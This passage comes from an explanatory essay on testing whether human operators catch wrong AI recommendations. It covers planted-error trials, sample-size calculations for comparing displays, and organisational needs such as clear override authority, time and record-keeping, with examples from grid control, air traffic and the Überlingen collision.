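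Test participants should be the people who will use the system. In the dermatology experiments, medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did, so a test on students could mislead a hospital about its physicians. The test should also include the deadlines and side tasks of the real job. If a grid operator will have five minutes to choose, a test with no time limit may measure checks that nobody would have time to make during a shift.

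Choosing how often the planted advice should be wrong is harder. People check less when software is usually right, so a test with many errors will make operators look more alert than they would be at work. If the real system is wrong 2% of the time, a test with the same error rate would need 500 recommendations to include ten errors, which would take an operator almost 17 hours at two minutes each. An organisation could spread the errors over a year of simulator training, or use a higher error rate and treat the share of errors caught as an optimistic estimate.

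Operators should know that some of the advice may be wrong, as it may be at work, but not how much or when. The organisation then measures four things:

1. the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject
2. the share of right recommendations that they reject
3. the time they take
4. their workload

From the first two, the organisation can calculate d′ and c, to check that operators haven't just become more suspicious of everything.

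Asking operators why they rejected a recommendation also helps, since somebody who rejects B on a hunch has not found the fog. But asking after every decision can change the result, as it may have done in one of the vehicle experiments. Asking at the end of the session is safer, although people may have forgotten some of their reasons by then.

The organisation should write down in advance what result would stop it from using the display. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any form of oversight can be defended afterwards as the best one possible. A manager who has already paid for the software will have a strong motive to defend it this way.

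### How many operators the test needs

Suppose operators reject 50% of wrong recommendations when they see the bare recommendation, and the organisation wants to know whether a new display raises this to 70%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of decisions about wrong advice needed for each display is

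n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.6. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 93.

This formula assumes that all the decisions are independent, but several decisions by one person are not. A sceptical operator will tend to reject more of everything. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by

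1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of planted errors per operator and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The test then needs about 260 decisions, or 27 operators, for each display. Comparing three displays with separate groups would take 81 operators, and more if the organisation uses a stricter significance level to allow for several comparisons.

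Nobody knows the correlation before a pilot study, and it matters a great deal. The table gives the number of operators for each display.

| Planted errors per operator | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| **10** | 14 | 27 | 43 |
| **20** | 10 | 23 | 40 |

Showing each operator more errors has diminishing returns. With a correlation of 0.2, the test needs at least 19 operators per display (93 × 0.2 = 18.6), however many errors each one sees. A smaller improvement would take many more operators to detect, about 109 per display for a rise from 50% to 60%.

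Even the test with 27 operators would give only a rough estimate of how much good advice operators reject. If 20% of the recommendations are wrong, each operator also sees 40 correct ones. If operators accept about 90% of those and the correlation is the same, the estimated difference between two displays in the acceptance rate for correct recommendations would have a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points.

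That margin is too wide to show whether the display is worth having. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, raising the share of errors that operators catch from 50% to 70% means they catch 4 more. If their acceptance of correct advice fell by just 5 points, they would also reject 4 more of the 80 correct recommendations, and the test could easily fail to detect that drop. The organisation would have to judge whether catching 4 more errors is worth losing 4 good recommendations.

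### What a small control room can do

Few control rooms could test a display on 81 operators. Only eight senior operators at TenneT were using GridOptions when it was evaluated. A small test is much more informative if each operator uses both displays, because comparing each operator's two results removes most of the effect of some operators being more sceptical than others.

If an operator's scepticism carries over completely from one display to the other, the test needs 93 × (1 − 0.2) / 10, or about 8, operators, each facing ten planted errors with each display. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small groups, so ten operators would be safer. If the scepticism carries over only partly, so that the correlation between decisions on different displays is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the number rises to 17.

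Half the operators should start with the old display and half with the new one. Otherwise, practice or tiredness could explain the result, as in the study of security alerts, where one version always came last. The tester also needs two matched sets of cases, because people would remember the errors from the first round. A gap of a few weeks between rounds helps too, but it can't undo everything people have learned. An operator who discovers from the new display that the software ignores traffic will probably think of traffic when using the old one too, so the new display will look less useful than it is.

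An even smaller test can still rule out a bad display, though it is much less useful for approving a good one. Suppose eight operators each see the same planted error and none of them catches it. If operators caught this error more than about 31% of the time, there would be less than a 5% chance of that result, so it is a good reason not to switch the system on. If all eight catch the error, the true rate could still be as low as about 69%, and they might do worse on a different error.

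Control rooms that use the same software could also pool their results, as long as their operators do similar work. A test that is too small for statistics can still help with training. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that an AI system "mirror" patterns in a person's decisions to make them aware of their biases. A supervisor could similarly go through the planted errors with each operator who missed them.

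### What a display cannot supply

In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi points out that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it. A 2002 accident that involved no AI shows how this can happen. Two aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

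Better graphics would not have fixed the staffing, phone and rule problems that German investigators reported in 2004. The Swiss controller in charge was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance work, the screen did not show its usual conflict warnings and the main phone line was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through. In the last minute, the controller told one crew to descend while their cockpit warning system was signalling a climb, and the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory.

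The operator's authority to override therefore has to be clear before an emergency. In the MAHALO experiment, only the Swedish controllers could reject advice outright. A count of rejections in Italy would not have measured the controllers' judgement, because the software didn't let them reject advice outright. A workplace can also weaken this authority informally. If operators have to justify rejections in writing but not acceptances, accepting will be easier on a busy shift.

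Operators also need enough time to use that authority. A grid operator with five minutes to act cannot use a check that takes six, however clear the display. EASA recommends that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Earlier warnings can help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design by Marot and colleagues in which the software alerts grid operators in advance when its confidence in its actions is low.

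People can detect some errors only by checking information that the AI system did not use, such as the radar positions in the fault experiment with the solution space diagram. The captain might get independent information by radioing B's tower, so the organisation has to make sure that somebody there will answer.

Training has to cover what to do when in doubt about a recommendation, as well as how to read the chart. EASA's objectives include procedures for when the system reports low confidence, or conditions outside those it was designed for. The researchers who ran the Spanish air traffic trials said controllers noticed every malfunction because of their training. The European legal requirement was slightly weakened in July 2026. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level.

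Finally, somebody has to act on operators' challenges. Yi suggests that AI systems in aviation record the information they received, the alternatives they considered and why they chose one. It is just as important to record what the screen showed, what the operator did and why, and how it turned out. The record should also allow for operators accepting only part of a recommendation, which was common among the intensive-care clinicians.

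The number of overrides is of little use by itself. If operators reject 2% of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the operators may have stopped checking. Planting errors is one of the few ways to find out which. Operators' reasons for overriding are more useful than the total. For example, the question about missing birth dates in the child-welfare trial should go to whoever maintains the model. TenneT's staff could review operators' objections whenever they update their shortlist of switching plans. If a captain reports that B has no stairs that fit the aircraft, someone has to add stair availability to the model or to the list of things captains check for themselves, because otherwise the software will recommend B to the next captain too.
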